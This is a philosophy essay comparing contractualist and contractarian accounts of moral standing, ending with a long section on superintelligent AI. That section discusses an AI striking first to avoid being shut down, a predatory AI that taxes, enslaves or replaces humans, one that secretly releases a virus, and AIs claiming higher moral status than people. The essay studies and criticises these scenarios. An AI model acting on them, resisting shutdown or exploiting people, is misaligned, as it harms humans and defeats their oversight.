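Contractualists who would rather include all sentient beings must accept much heavier demands. Scanlon admits that his way of comparing reasons already tends to produce very demanding requirements among human beings. Suppose that ploughing a field kills 200 mice, and that the fifty people who eat the grain could live on something duller. Each mouse loses its life, while each person would lose only some enjoyment at mealtimes. A trustee for any one of the mice seems able to reject a principle that permits the ploughing. A contractualist might reply that a mouse loses much less by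 dying than a person does, but to justify the ploughing she would have to show that it also loses less than a person does by eating dull meals. She would then need to compare the goods of different creatures, which Scanlon required in 1982 without explaining how to do it.

Including animals also makes it harder to explain why the captain should care about the result of the test, because he can't have a relation of mutual recognition with the dog. Suikkanen points out that contractualists may appeal to other reasons, such as avoiding serious harm or respecting a creature's capacity for sensation, emotion and caring relationships. These are good reasons, and they apply equally to the disabled man. But they don't depend on the idea of a contract, and a utilitarian will ask why they aren't enough for the forty adults as well.

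## Whether contractualists prove equal status or assume it

The forty adults on the island can assess reasons, so Scanlon's theory covers them without any argument about trustees or species. A contractarian will still ask why the captain should accept that their objections count as much as his own. Rawls protects the islanders by imagining that the captain might turn out to be one of them, and Scanlon by comparing their thirst with the crew's lost day. Both methods treat the islanders as the captain's moral equals from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every form of contractualism rests on the equal moral status of persons, and contractualists don't claim to show what is reasonable from outside the moral point of view. A captain who rejects this starting point can agree that everything else follows from it and still keep taking the water.

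The complaint is about the contractualists' premise, not their reasoning. Every argument needs premises, but the premise that everyone has equal status seems too close to the conclusion. Someone who asks whether weak people have moral standing would learn only that they have it if everyone does.

### Starting from greed

In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, Gauthier (1979) describes an argument he thinks would be better. He imagines being offered a choice of pieces of cake and greedily taking the largest. When somebody complains that this isn't fair, he replies that he wasn't trying to be fair. Gauthier wants to show a person like this that some fairness follows from preferences that person already has, so he starts from a theory of rational choice that "itself raises no moral issues".

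Gauthier rejects two shortcuts. The first is to say that the greedy man really prefers to consider other people. Gauthier compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who paid words extra to make them mean what he liked. The second is to say that reason requires each of us to take account of everyone's preferences. Gauthier thinks that all the arguments for this view of reason tacitly rely on moral considerations, though he admits that he is being dogmatic here.

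In his 1983 lectures, Gauthier illustrates his view of reasons with a nuclear waste site. If he is more likely to survive with the site in Antarctica than in Allegheny County, where he lived, he has a reason to choose Antarctica. On the view he attributes to the philosopher G. E. Moore, anyone else making the choice would have that reason too, because his survival would be a reason for everyone. Gauthier thinks his survival gives other people no reason unless they stand in some suitable relation to it, such as caring about him. On Gauthier's view, the islanders' thirst gives them a reason to hide their water but gives an indifferent captain no reason to leave it alone.

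Gauthier also accuses Rawls of the fault Rawls found in utilitarianism, which is failing to take seriously the distinction between persons. He argues that the parties in the original position can't distinguish themselves from one another, so they have nothing to bargain about. He wants a theory in which people keep all their own talents and concerns. Gauthier describes the original position fairly, but his objection does not apply to Scanlon, who lets people know who they are. Taking people's differences seriously also need not mean letting the more talented person get better terms.

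### Whether intuitions count as evidence

A contractualist could say that equal standing needs no proof, because nearly everyone who thinks about the ship agrees that the crew would wrong the islanders. Rawls gives such judgments some weight in his method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts general principles and considered judgments to each other until they fit. Gauthier says he is not concerned with reflective equilibrium, because traditional morality may be only a "ragbag" of views with no single rationale. Narveson is equally suspicious and, according to Pope's *Is Contractarianism Serious (Or Just Clever)?*, defines intuition as "the philosopher's word for seat-of-the-pants judgment".

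Contractarians have some grounds for distrusting intuitions about who matters, since people's confident judgments on this have often suited their own interests. But contractarians rely on intuitions too. Pope reports one critic's reply that prudence and even logic rest on intuitions, because everybody has to start from ideas they happen to have. The captain fills his barrels today because he believes that his thirst next week gives him a reason to, and he would have trouble proving this to someone who cared only about the present. A contractarian can answer that the captain accepts this judgment and rejects the one about the islanders. That makes prudence a better premise for persuading him, but it doesn't show that prudence is better justified.

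The same critic argues that an account of why torture is wrong must include how it feels to the victim, or it isn't an account of morality. Pope suggests that Narveson could reply by distinguishing truisms about what morality is from claims within morality. If a man says that killing his mother would be immoral but that this gives him no reason not to do it, we wonder whether he knows what "immoral" means. If he says that the suffering of torture victims doesn't matter, we understand him and are outraged. Narveson could then claim that contractarianism is consistent with the truism that morality gives us reasons to act, since self-interest gives everyone a reason to be moral, while his critics merely insist on a moral claim that he disputes.

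The reply is clever, but the truism is only that moral obligations give people reasons, not that those reasons must come from self-interest. Most people would say that a man's reason not to kill his mother is that she would die.

Even Gauthier had to rely on intuitions. In his 1979 article, he imagines a planet with two large islands. The Purple People have built a just and comfortable society on one, while the Green People have squandered the resources of the other and are close to collapse. When the Purples discover the Greens, they find that the planet can't support both populations at the Purples' standard of living, and that they could wipe out the Greens without risk.

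Some Purples want to give up their comforts to rescue the Greens. Others want to trade with the Greens, starting from what each side has now. A third group wants to leave the Greens alone. A fourth group, whom Gauthier calls Hobbists, wants to kill the Greens and take their resources. From the standpoint of mutual advantage, the Hobbists are right, because the Purples would gain more by killing the Greens than by any cooperation with them.

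Gauthier won't accept this, even if the Purples feel nothing for the Greens. "But surely we should want to say that it would be wrong", he writes, and he adds that the Greens might even have rights. He needs something like the Lockean proviso to defend this view, and he concedes that he sees no defence against the Hobbists without it. He later tried to show that rational people would accept the proviso, but in 1979 he wanted it because the theory without it permitted a massacre. This reasoning is very close to reflective equilibrium, in which a strong judgment about a case can count against a principle.

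### Is Scanlon's test circular?

Some critics think that Scanlon assumes far more than equality. They argue that anyone can reasonably reject a principle because it permits wrong actions, so we have to know which actions are wrong before we can use his test, and then we don't need it. The same problem seems to arise if people can reject a principle for being unfair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Scanlon's behalf that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible objection. An objection has to concern what happens to a person or how a principle treats her, and we discover what is wrong by comparing such objections. Suppose a lawn will survive only if at least nine people in ten keep off it, and a proposed rule allows only members of a privileged racial minority to walk on it. Even if the alternative is that nobody walks on the lawn, everyone else can object that the rule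 treats race as a reason for giving people benefits, and so fails to respect the people it excludes.

This answers the charge of circularity in the case of the spring, because an islander can describe her thirst without moral words. It is less successful in the case of the lawn. The complaint, as the encyclopedia describes it, is that the rule "illicitly" gives weight to race, and a person who thought race a proper ground for privileges would not find the rule disrespectful.

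Even where the test isn't circular, its results depend on counting everyone's objections equally. Suppose going thirsty is ten times as bad as losing a day at sea, but we give armed people's objections twenty times the weight of anyone else's. The crew could then reject a principle that protects the spring. This biased test is no more circular than Scanlon's, since we could work out its results without knowing in advance which acts are wrong. Scanlon has good reasons for preferring his own test, but they are moral reasons, which the captain may not accept.

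### What the contractualist can say to the captain

Contractualists can admit all this and say that they are trying to explain what people owe to one another, without promising that the explanation will move everyone. If a historian proves that a government promised land to a people in a treaty, the proof is still sound even if the government doesn't care. The comparison is imperfect because the captain denies the contractualist's premise, whereas the government may accept the historian's evidence. But it shows that an argument can be correct even if it fails to move somebody.

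Contractualists can also try to show the captain that he already accepts part of the premise. If a bigger ship stole his water, he would probably resent it, and resenting it means thinking that the other crew had a reason to leave the water alone. If his thirst gave them a reason, he would have to explain why the islanders' thirst gives him none. He could avoid this by seeing the bigger ship as he sees a storm, as a danger that can't wrong him. That view is consistent, but he would have to give up complaining about how anybody treats him.

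The contractarian has nothing better to offer this captain. Gauthier has a real argument for someone who needs other people's cooperation, but the crew doesn't need the islanders'. The contractualist may give the captain a premise he can refuse, but the contractarian agrees with him that he has no reason to spare the spring. Even among people who do need others, Gauthier leaves some sceptics unanswered. Anita Superson argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he answers only those who ask why they should be moral, and not those who think it enough to act morally without moral motives or those who deny that there are any moral truths.

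### Southwood's objections to self-interest

Nicholas Southwood, in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), argues that avoiding moral premises causes serious problems for contractarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his two criticisms the normativity objection and the impartiality objection.

According to the normativity objection, self-interest is the wrong kind of reason for a moral duty. Suppose the valley farmer cheats the hill farmer and so loses a useful partner. If her reason for being honest was her own gain, her mistake is like selling a good cow too cheaply. She ought to be annoyed with herself for being irrational, but she has no reason to feel guilty about what she did to her neighbour.

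The encyclopedia offers several replies. One is that other people's concerns do enter Gauthier's theory, through both the proviso and the bargain. They do, but the valley farmer has to consider her neighbour's concerns only because she wants something from him. Another reply is that Kant's theory has the same problem, since it appeals to the agent's own rationality. That may be a fair criticism of Kant, but it applies less clearly to Scanlon, who bases the reason to be moral on a relation with other people.

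The most promising reply draws on Gauthier's last chapter, where he describes people whose feelings have developed through living by fair terms. These people would feel guilty when they cheated. Southwood could ask whether their guilt is more than a useful habit. A contractarian might answer by distinguishing why a duty exists from whom it is owed to. If a father can accept a rule for his son's sake that creates duties to other children, the valley farmer can accept one for her own sake that creates duties to her neighbour. This seems to show that guilt can make sense within contractarianism, but only toward people whom the agreement protects.

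Southwood's impartiality objection is that all human beings are owed certain duties whatever their powers or abilities, and that no theory based on each person's own preferences can explain this. The encyclopedia calls this a serious problem. But as an answer to the captain, the objection assumes that everyone has equal standing, which is what he wanted someone to prove. It does show how much a contractarian must give up, which will seem too much to people who trust their moral judgments more than Gauthier trusted his.

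### Equality among bargainers

Contractarians also assume some equality. Gauthier says that human beings are equally rational, so a policy that is rational for one person must be rational for everyone. If a certain concession weren't rational for one person, it wouldn't be rational for anybody, and they would never reach an agreement. From this he derives equal relative concessions, which divide the farmers' surplus of 30 units evenly.

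But two people can be equally rational and still expect different shares. Economists can represent differences in bargaining strength by a number *α* between 0 and 1. If *x* is the valley farmer's share and *y* the hill farmer's, one standard solution picks the division of their 100 units that maximises

(*x* − 60)^*α* × (*y* − 10)^(1 − *α*)

For the two farmers, this gives *x* = 60 + 30*α*.

| Valley farmer's bargaining strength (*α*) | Valley farmer's share | Hill farmer's share |
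|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 80 | 20 |
| 9/10 | 87 | 13 |

All three divisions leave both farmers better off than they would be alone. The valley farmer might have a higher *α* because her barn is full and she can wait longer for a deal. Both farmers could even follow the same principle, that whoever can wait longer concedes less. To get an even split, Gauthier has to assume that the bargainers are symmetrically placed, meaning that they differ only in their payoffs.

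John Thrasher (2014) argues that symmetry of this kind is a substantive constraint that contractarians are not entitled to assume. Johanna Thoma (2015), among others, defends such assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two defenses that don't appeal to morality. One is that symmetry follows from rationality itself, and the other is that the parties have strategic reasons to accept it. It is hard to see how symmetry could follow from rationality, since taking advantage of a full barn is not irrational. The strategic argument is better, because people who resent the terms may not keep them, but like Gauthier's argument for the proviso, it would not persuade the crew.

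Thrasher's criticism makes it harder for contractarians to claim that only their opponents build equality into the contract. But it doesn't make the two families equally demanding, because symmetry holds only among people who already have a place in the bargain, so the bedridden neighbour and the islanders get nothing from it. Contractualists also can't establish their own premise by pointing out that others have premises too.

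The philosopher Jean Hampton used a contractarian test but openly added a moral premise. In *Feminist Contractarianism* (1993), she asks whether both people in a relationship could reasonably accept how it distributes burdens and benefits if each set aside affection and duty and considered only her own interests. Suppose a woman does all the housework and says she doesn't mind because she loves her husband. Because the test excludes her love, it can show that he is exploiting it. Gauthier similarly worried that sociality "becomes a source of exploitation" when fellow-feeling leads people to accept arrangements that would otherwise be a burden to them.

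Hampton takes from Kant the idea that every person has equal worth. She uses self-interest to stop people from forgetting their own worth but, unlike Gauthier, does not think it creates the woman's claim. She also doubts that people who valued one another only for the benefits of cooperation would keep their agreements. She uses the contract to find out what equal worth requires, but doesn't claim that it proves anyone has such worth.

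Other feminist philosophers would rather avoid this premise. According to the encyclopedia, Ruth Sample's work suggests that a Hobbesian theory can explain what is exploitative about some caring relationships without assuming that people have intrinsic value. This argument would work better on a selfish husband who would lose a great deal if his wife left. If he could easily replace her, Hampton's premise would still imply that his behaviour is wrong, while an argument from his own advantage might not.

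### Agreements among the powerful

Strong people have also made agreements at the expense of the weak. Carole Pateman argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1989) that men had an implicit contract to enforce patriarchy, and Mills made a similar argument about white supremacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these contracts have moral, political and epistemological terms. Under these terms, members of the dominant group value their own lives more highly than other people's, deprive the others of political power, and regard themselves as intellectually superior. Pateman later described a "settler contract" by which colonists took native peoples' land.

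Such arrangements benefited those who made them, which is awkward for anyone who bases morality on mutual advantage. According to the encyclopedia, however, racial and sexual contracts were fundamentally irrational because they left out women and non-white people, who can benefit others and return benefits.

That conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose that settlers and a native people would each produce and keep 60 units under fair cooperation. If the settlers enslave the native people, total production falls to 90 units, but the settlers' share rises to 80.

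| Arrangement | Settlers | Native people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cooperation | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Forced labour | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Forced labour wastes 30 units, but the settlers still gain 20 from it. The native people's ability to contribute shows that the settlers could gain from fair cooperation, but not that they would gain more from it than from domination. Enslaving people would be irrational if guards and rebellions cost the settlers more than 20 units and profitable if they cost less, but it would be equally unjust either way. Gauthier would say that the settlers have violated the proviso, but he still has to explain why people who can take what they want by force should accept it. The encyclopedia acknowledges that if contracts that allow such domination turned out to be rational, they would count against contractarianism, because the theory would then seem to justify racism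 and sexism.

A contractualist can condemn the settlers whatever the guards cost, but the history of these contracts is a warning to contractualists too. The encyclopedia cites Patricia Williams's criticism that contract theory treated white men as independent wills and Black people and women as dependent and irrational. Someone can sincerely believe that all persons are equal and still deny that certain people are fully persons. An ability condition makes this easier, because the powerful can claim that others don't meet it.

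Contractualists can at least point out that the people whom settlers and slaveholders excluded could assess reasons as well as anybody, so those who denied it were wrong about the facts as well as wrong morally. Pateman and Mills disagree about whether this is enough to save the idea of a contract. In *Contract and Domination* (2007), Pateman holds that contract theory essentially permits domination. Mills thinks philosophers can rescue it by starting from existing injustices and asking how to end them, and he applies this approach to reparations for slavery. But he assumes moral equality, so he would be no more able than Scanlon to persuade a settler who denied it.

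### Standing and the captain's own reasons

The contractarian's complaint confuses whether the islanders have moral standing with whether the captain has a reason of his own to respect it. Suppose his insurers refuse to cover ships that leave people without water. He then has a strong reason to spare the spring, but it is the same kind of reason he might have to avoid damaging a lighthouse. It doesn't show that he could wrong the islanders. If the insurers change their policy, he loses this reason, though nothing about the islanders has changed.

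It is harder to say whether the islanders could have standing if the captain had no reason to respect it. Narveson would say they couldn't, because an obligation gives everyone a reason to act. Scanlon can agree and still insist that the islanders' thirst already gives the captain a reason, whether or not he cares about it. Narveson and Scanlon disagree about where reasons come from, as Gauthier and Moore do about the waste site, and describing another imaginary agreement won't settle that disagreement.

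If the captain would gain nothing by sparing the islanders, they are certainly in danger. But to conclude that they have no standing, a contractarian needs the further premise that all reasons depend on the agent's own preferences. Gauthier believed this, but he did not claim to have proved it in his lectures. He said it would be absurd to think he could refute the traditions of Plato and Kant in a few words, and proposed to bypass them by arguing from the egoist's own premises. If no duty to the islanders follows from those premises, that may be because there is no duty, or because Gauthier granted the egoist too much.

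## When one party is far more capable than the other

The crew's advantage over the islanders comes from guns and ends when the ship sails. A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at almost every task, could have a lasting advantage over everyone. It would come closer than any emperor to being Hobbes's agent of irresistible power. Several writers have asked what such a system would have reason to do to people, and others have asked what it would owe them.

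### Why a predator might hold back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI will buy. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

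Thompson first supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that a rival would take less. People can move part of their production to the rival's territory. The AI can therefore take everything this year and much less afterwards, or take a moderate amount every year, which Thompson calls taxation. Next he supposes that people have nowhere to go. The AI still faces much the same choice, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Here Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with secure control has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce.

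Let *S* be what the AI gets by stealing everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it gets every year by skimming or taxing. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. It will hold back if

*T* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*). If the three amounts are 100, 20 and 60 units, the AI holds back as long as next year's zinc is worth at least half as much to it as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan.

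In his last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which makes them not worth robbing. If the AI wants them to produce more zinc, it must pay for it in advance.

| Situation | Patient AI | Impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can flee to a rival | Skims every year | Takes everything, then people flee |
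| People cannot leave | Taxes every year | Takes everything, every year |
| AI has one chance to take | Pays in advance | Ignores people, who live at subsistence |

Thompson's payoffs only partly support his claim that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next. He gives people the same loss whether a patient AI taxes them or skims, so losing the chance to flee hurts them only if the AI is impatient. When a patient AI pays in advance, they get their highest payoff, the same as in ordinary trade. This result depends on the AI being unable to force people to work. An AI that could force them to mine zinc would not need to offer them credit. Thompson also considers an AI that enslaves people, and he thinks a patient one would be a "rational slave-owner" that would provide food, health care and education if these raised output.

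He concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it is short-sighted. But his model omits the possibility that the AI has a better use for the places where people live. Suppose it could clear them away and install machines that produce nothing for three years and 100 units every year after that. With the same figures as before, its choices have these total values:

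| Value of next year's zinc (*δ*) | Steal | Tax | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 113 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 130 | 150 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 280 | 600 | 729 |

A fairly patient AI taxes people, but a very patient one gets rid of them. Thompson argues that even an AI that is better than people at mining may leave the mining to them, because its computing power has more valuable uses. That is possible, but people are safe only if it is true, and the AI's patience alone does not ensure that.

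### Restraint without standing

Even where Thompson's model predicts restraint, that restraint doesn't give people moral standing. The AI leaves them some zinc to protect its own future supply, as a farmer leaves some honey in the hive. If it took more than served its interests, it would be making a mistake, but nobody would have a complaint against it. At every step it does whatever benefits it most, so it isn't even a constrained maximizer of Gauthier's kind, which gives up gains to keep an agreement with a partner.

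The AI also has an interest in total output, not in each person who contributes to it. A taxed population includes infants who will one day work, but also people who never will, and such a ruler would have no reason to leave them anything. However, their relatives might produce less out of grief, or might be willing to pay for their keep. The unproductive would then depend on how much their relatives' work was worth to the AI, much as they depend on influential friends in a contractarian bargain.

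Only trade on credit involves anything like an agreement, since the AI pays first and people promise to deliver zinc later. In the model, however, people keep the promise because the AI would otherwise seize what little they had. Gauthier would want both sides to be disposed to keep such promises, but a superintelligence has little need of that disposition. His argument assumes that people can usually tell a cooperator from a cheat. A system that understood people much better than they understood it could pass for a cooperator for as long as this was useful.

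The critic of Gauthier who invented Big and Little draws a similar lesson. He fears that philosophers who try to derive decent behaviour from rational choice will also start to predict it. He warns against expecting a paperclip-making AI to become a cooperative liberal once it is clever enough, because advanced AI systems might be to us as Big is to Little. Most of this criticism does not apply to Thompson, who expects only good management, not kindness. But Thompson also suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate, or to due process before it takes anything, so that people would invest more. Human rulers have made such commitments, but often to subjects who could make trouble if the ruler broke them. If a superintelligence broke its word, people could respond only by producing less, which would not matter to it once it no longer needed their work.

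### Freedom for AIs as a bargain

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the idea of mutual advantage to a time when AIs have their own goals and are about as capable as people, so neither side can easily defeat the other. Under present law such an AI is its owner's property, and an owner who discovers those goals will want to shut it down or reprogram it. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and people, knowing this, have a reason to strike before it does.

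In their model, humans and an AI each get 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, just as each player in Gauthier's coin game does better by showing tails. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, since it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, because people would gain by breaking that promise later.

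Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. People and AIs could then trade, perhaps computing power for a cancer drug. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. This ignores the lower value of later gains, but Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. However, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the present value of a gain of 1 that arrives one exchange later. That is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994, which is easy to meet if an exchange takes a second and much harder if it takes a month. The possibility of trade also doesn't guarantee peace, because if either side expects an attack, it still does best to attack.

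The proposal also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein explain how they might, even if AIs were better at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that time. Likewise, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't run on chips. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need, and it can do the work with less than a person needs to stay alive, hiring the person wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

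*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that builds on their proposal, explicitly assumes that AIs with their own goals will appear before any of them can overpower humanity. It argues that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal them and risk prison or deactivation. A commenter replies that the same AI would still look for ways around any law that left it with fewer paperclips. For example, it might secretly release a virus, despite a 40 per cent chance of getting caught, if it expected this to double its wealth. The post's author answers that people with conflicting aims mostly live in peace because institutions make peace worthwhile. The commenter thinks this underrates how much most people want to fit in, a desire an AI may not share.

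Salib and Goldstein's proposal, like Hobbes's argument for peace, is most persuasive when the parties are roughly equal. They choose rights by their effect on human safety, not by AIs' moral standing, so they would deny AIs any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. They leave open whether AIs have a welfare that matters morally. People's protection would be just as conditional, and it would lapse if they had nothing left to offer. A much more capable AI might bring this about itself. If it designed the economy, its choices would determine whether people could contribute, as Buchanan's point about cooperative schemes implies.

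### What a superior being would owe

For contractualists, people's standing doesn't depend on what they have to offer. An AI able to assess reasons would owe people a justification for its actions whether or not it needed anything from them, and they might owe it one too. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (*Artificial Persons*, 2026) argue that an AI could meet Rawls's test for moral personality, by having a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life, without being able to feel anything. They doubt that present systems meet the test, but think developers may soon be able to build one that does.

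Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also worry that AI persons would not meet the conditions under which Rawls thought questions of justice arise. An AI that can copy itself and live indefinitely may not be roughly equal to us in power, and it may not need our cooperation, just as Aristotle remarked that gods have no need to live in a city. But if Stark is right that Rawls doesn't need the condition of rough equality, a lack of rough equality removes only a selfish reason to cooperate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that these differences would change what each kind of person could claim but would not remove the grounds for having claims.

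A superior being could still try to argue, in contractualism's own terms, that it owes people less because they are not capable enough to be owed reasons.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives this argument some support in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, although he is writing about whether people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions. He imagines people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one scenario, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies, so they breed anteaters to kill, and some of the anteaters eat ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. A superintelligence might have options equally far beyond us. It could then say that it owes us no more justification than the captain owes the islanders' dog.

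A fixed threshold is a good answer to most of this. The ability condition requires the capacity to assess reasons, but not to assess every reason. A patient who can't follow the chemistry of a drug can still ask what it will do to her and object to the answer. If a superintelligence drained a city's reservoir for a project nobody could understand, the residents would still understand their thirst. Its greater intelligence would not excuse the AI from having to show that its purpose justified their thirst.

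The answer works less well when people cannot understand what is at stake for them. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a council of human experts debates what ants would want if they understood relativity, and sends some of the ants off at close to the speed of light. The ants' trustee belongs to the stronger species and relies mostly on its own opinions. People in this position would still have moral standing, but no say in what was decided for them. A superintelligence might make a better trustee than the council, since, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out, an AI trained on a vast body of human writing may understand our point of view far better than we understand its, but people would have difficulty checking its work.

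One can also fairly ask why the threshold for moral standing should stay where humans put it. Scanlon can reply that anyone who can ask for a reason and judge the answer can take part in mutual recognition, which doesn't require greater intelligence. The reply is sound, but a being whose justifications to its own kind were far richer than ours might barely count ours as justifications. Contractualists who include every creature with a point of view have a safer position here. They don't require a dog to understand reasons in order to have moral standing, so a superintelligence could not use that requirement to exclude humans.

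### Heavier objections

A superior being could also accept that people are its equals but argue that it has more to lose. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of three books on the subject, raises the possibility that the interests of AI systems, individually or together, outweigh those of human beings. Suppose a generator can keep alive either a woman with forty years ahead of her or an AI with a thousand years ahead of it, but not both. The AI's years would all be at least as good as hers. If we compare only what each would lose, the AI has a much stronger objection to being switched off.

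A threshold doesn't help the woman, because it gives people equal moral standing without making their potential losses equal. Scanlon allows that the strength of a reason may depend on how badly off someone would otherwise be. If the AI has already had five hundred good years, the woman can object that her life would be much shorter than the AI's. If the AI is new, she can't say this, and contractualists may have to accept that its objection is stronger.

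The strength of the AI's claim depends on what it stands to lose, not on its power. A powerful AI that someone could restore from a backup next week would lose only a week, while a weak one with no backup might lose everything. Greater ability can also add to what the AI owes, as it does for the strong swimmer. If the AI could build a second generator with little sacrifice, it would have to build one.

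Numbers create a more serious problem, because the ability to copy oneself could directly increase one's moral weight. Suppose three people are on one rock and an AI is on the other, and the AI splits into four copies before the rescue boat arrives. If all seven have the same amount to lose, Scanlon's 1998 view lets numbers break the tie, so the rescuer would have to save the four copies, although a single AI would have lost to the three people. His 2025 argument about the two rocks gives the same result. A contractualist could reject any principle that lets a party strengthen its case by multiplying itself, because it would make everyone else's claims insecure. But this objection works only against copies made for that purpose. If the four had existed for years and led separate lives, it would be hard to deny that they should count as four.

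### A status above persons

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether some beings might matter more than people do, as most of us think people matter more than frogs. He describes three ways this might come about. A being might have much more of something that already gives people standing, such as rationality or the capacity for joy. It might have some further property that we cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might divide and merge at will, making it impossible to count, so that nobody could say whether it deserved the consideration due to one person or to a hundred.

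Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more because of its higher moral status, not because the interests are stronger. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks the weight of an interest should depend on the status of whoever has it. If an AI had six times a person's status, an inconvenience that lowered its welfare by 2 units would count as 12, and would outweigh an injury that lowered a person's welfare by 10. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that such beings could gain a legitimate dominant claim on scarce resources, even at humanity's expense.

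Rawls's range property rules out the version of the argument that appeals to having more of what we have, because a being a thousand times more rational than we are is still one person among others. Schwitzgebel finds this egalitarian reply plausible, since nobody thinks that more rational people, or people who feel more joy and sorrow, deserve greater consideration. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also defend it. They argue that ranking persons by how richly they can feel would produce a caste system, and that it would rank human beings too, so that someone who feels little pleasure or pain would no longer be a full person. Ranking by intelligence would also rank human beings in this way.

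A threshold for moral standing does not rule out a second, higher threshold. If standing can come from more than one property, as Schwitzgebel notes, there is no clear reason to think human beings have all of those properties. Contractualists who place persons above animals because of a capacity that animals lack cannot easily deny that something could be placed above persons.

Kantian contractualists can still ask what the AI's higher status would consist of. On their account, to have standing is to be owed a justification, and it is hard to see how anyone could be owed one more than somebody else is. The unknown property would probably give the AI extra objections, as the ability to reason gives an adult an objection to manipulation that a dog doesn't have. It would not follow that the AI's ordinary losses counted six times as much as a person's. A principle that counted them this way would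 also need a justification that people could assess, and they would have only the AI's word that the property existed and mattered. Such a status may still be possible, but a superior being could not rely on it while claiming to treat people as beings to whom it owed reasons.

### The pets of kind owners

Suppose the AI accepts all this and treats people well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would still have lost their freedom. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, which holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does, so even a benevolent dictator dominates his subjects. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", in response to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as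 pets.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a superintelligence, even a friendly one that consulted them and did what they wanted. He holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced. People could reason with a superintelligence but could not stop it. Sparrow thinks they would be unfree even if it were certain never to want to harm anyone, because it could still do so if it wanted to, though he admits that this case strains republican intuitions. In his view, only an AI that *could not* act against people's interests would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence like that. He concludes that if research might really lead to superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt it.

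Contractualists may be able to share this complaint even if the AI never acts on a principle that anyone could reasonably reject, and so no act of its has wronged anyone. Scanlon's test also applies to principles about who may hold power. People who lived at an AI's mercy could object that they had no security, as the islanders could object to a rule that left every crew free to drain the spring. Sparrow describes how such people would try to guess the AI's wishes and avoid displeasing it, and how hard it would be for them to make plans.

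That objection weakens if people know that the AI will never harm them. They could still appeal to another generic reason, that people want control over their own lives. Someone whose every choice depends on another's permission has lost some of that control, even if the other always grants it. A contractualist can therefore recognize Sparrow's complaint, but as one objection to compare with others. If the AI would save millions of children from early death, the children's objections to a ban on building it might be stronger. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. A contractarian like Gauthier can say less, because people who had nothing to bargain with could not insist on any check on the AI's power.

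People could direct their complaint at the developers instead of the AI, which did not choose to be so powerful. The developers decide for everyone else whether to create something that nobody can overrule. Until the AI exists, laws and protests can still influence them. Once it exists, it owes people a justification under contractualism, but that obligation does not give them the means to refuse a bad one.
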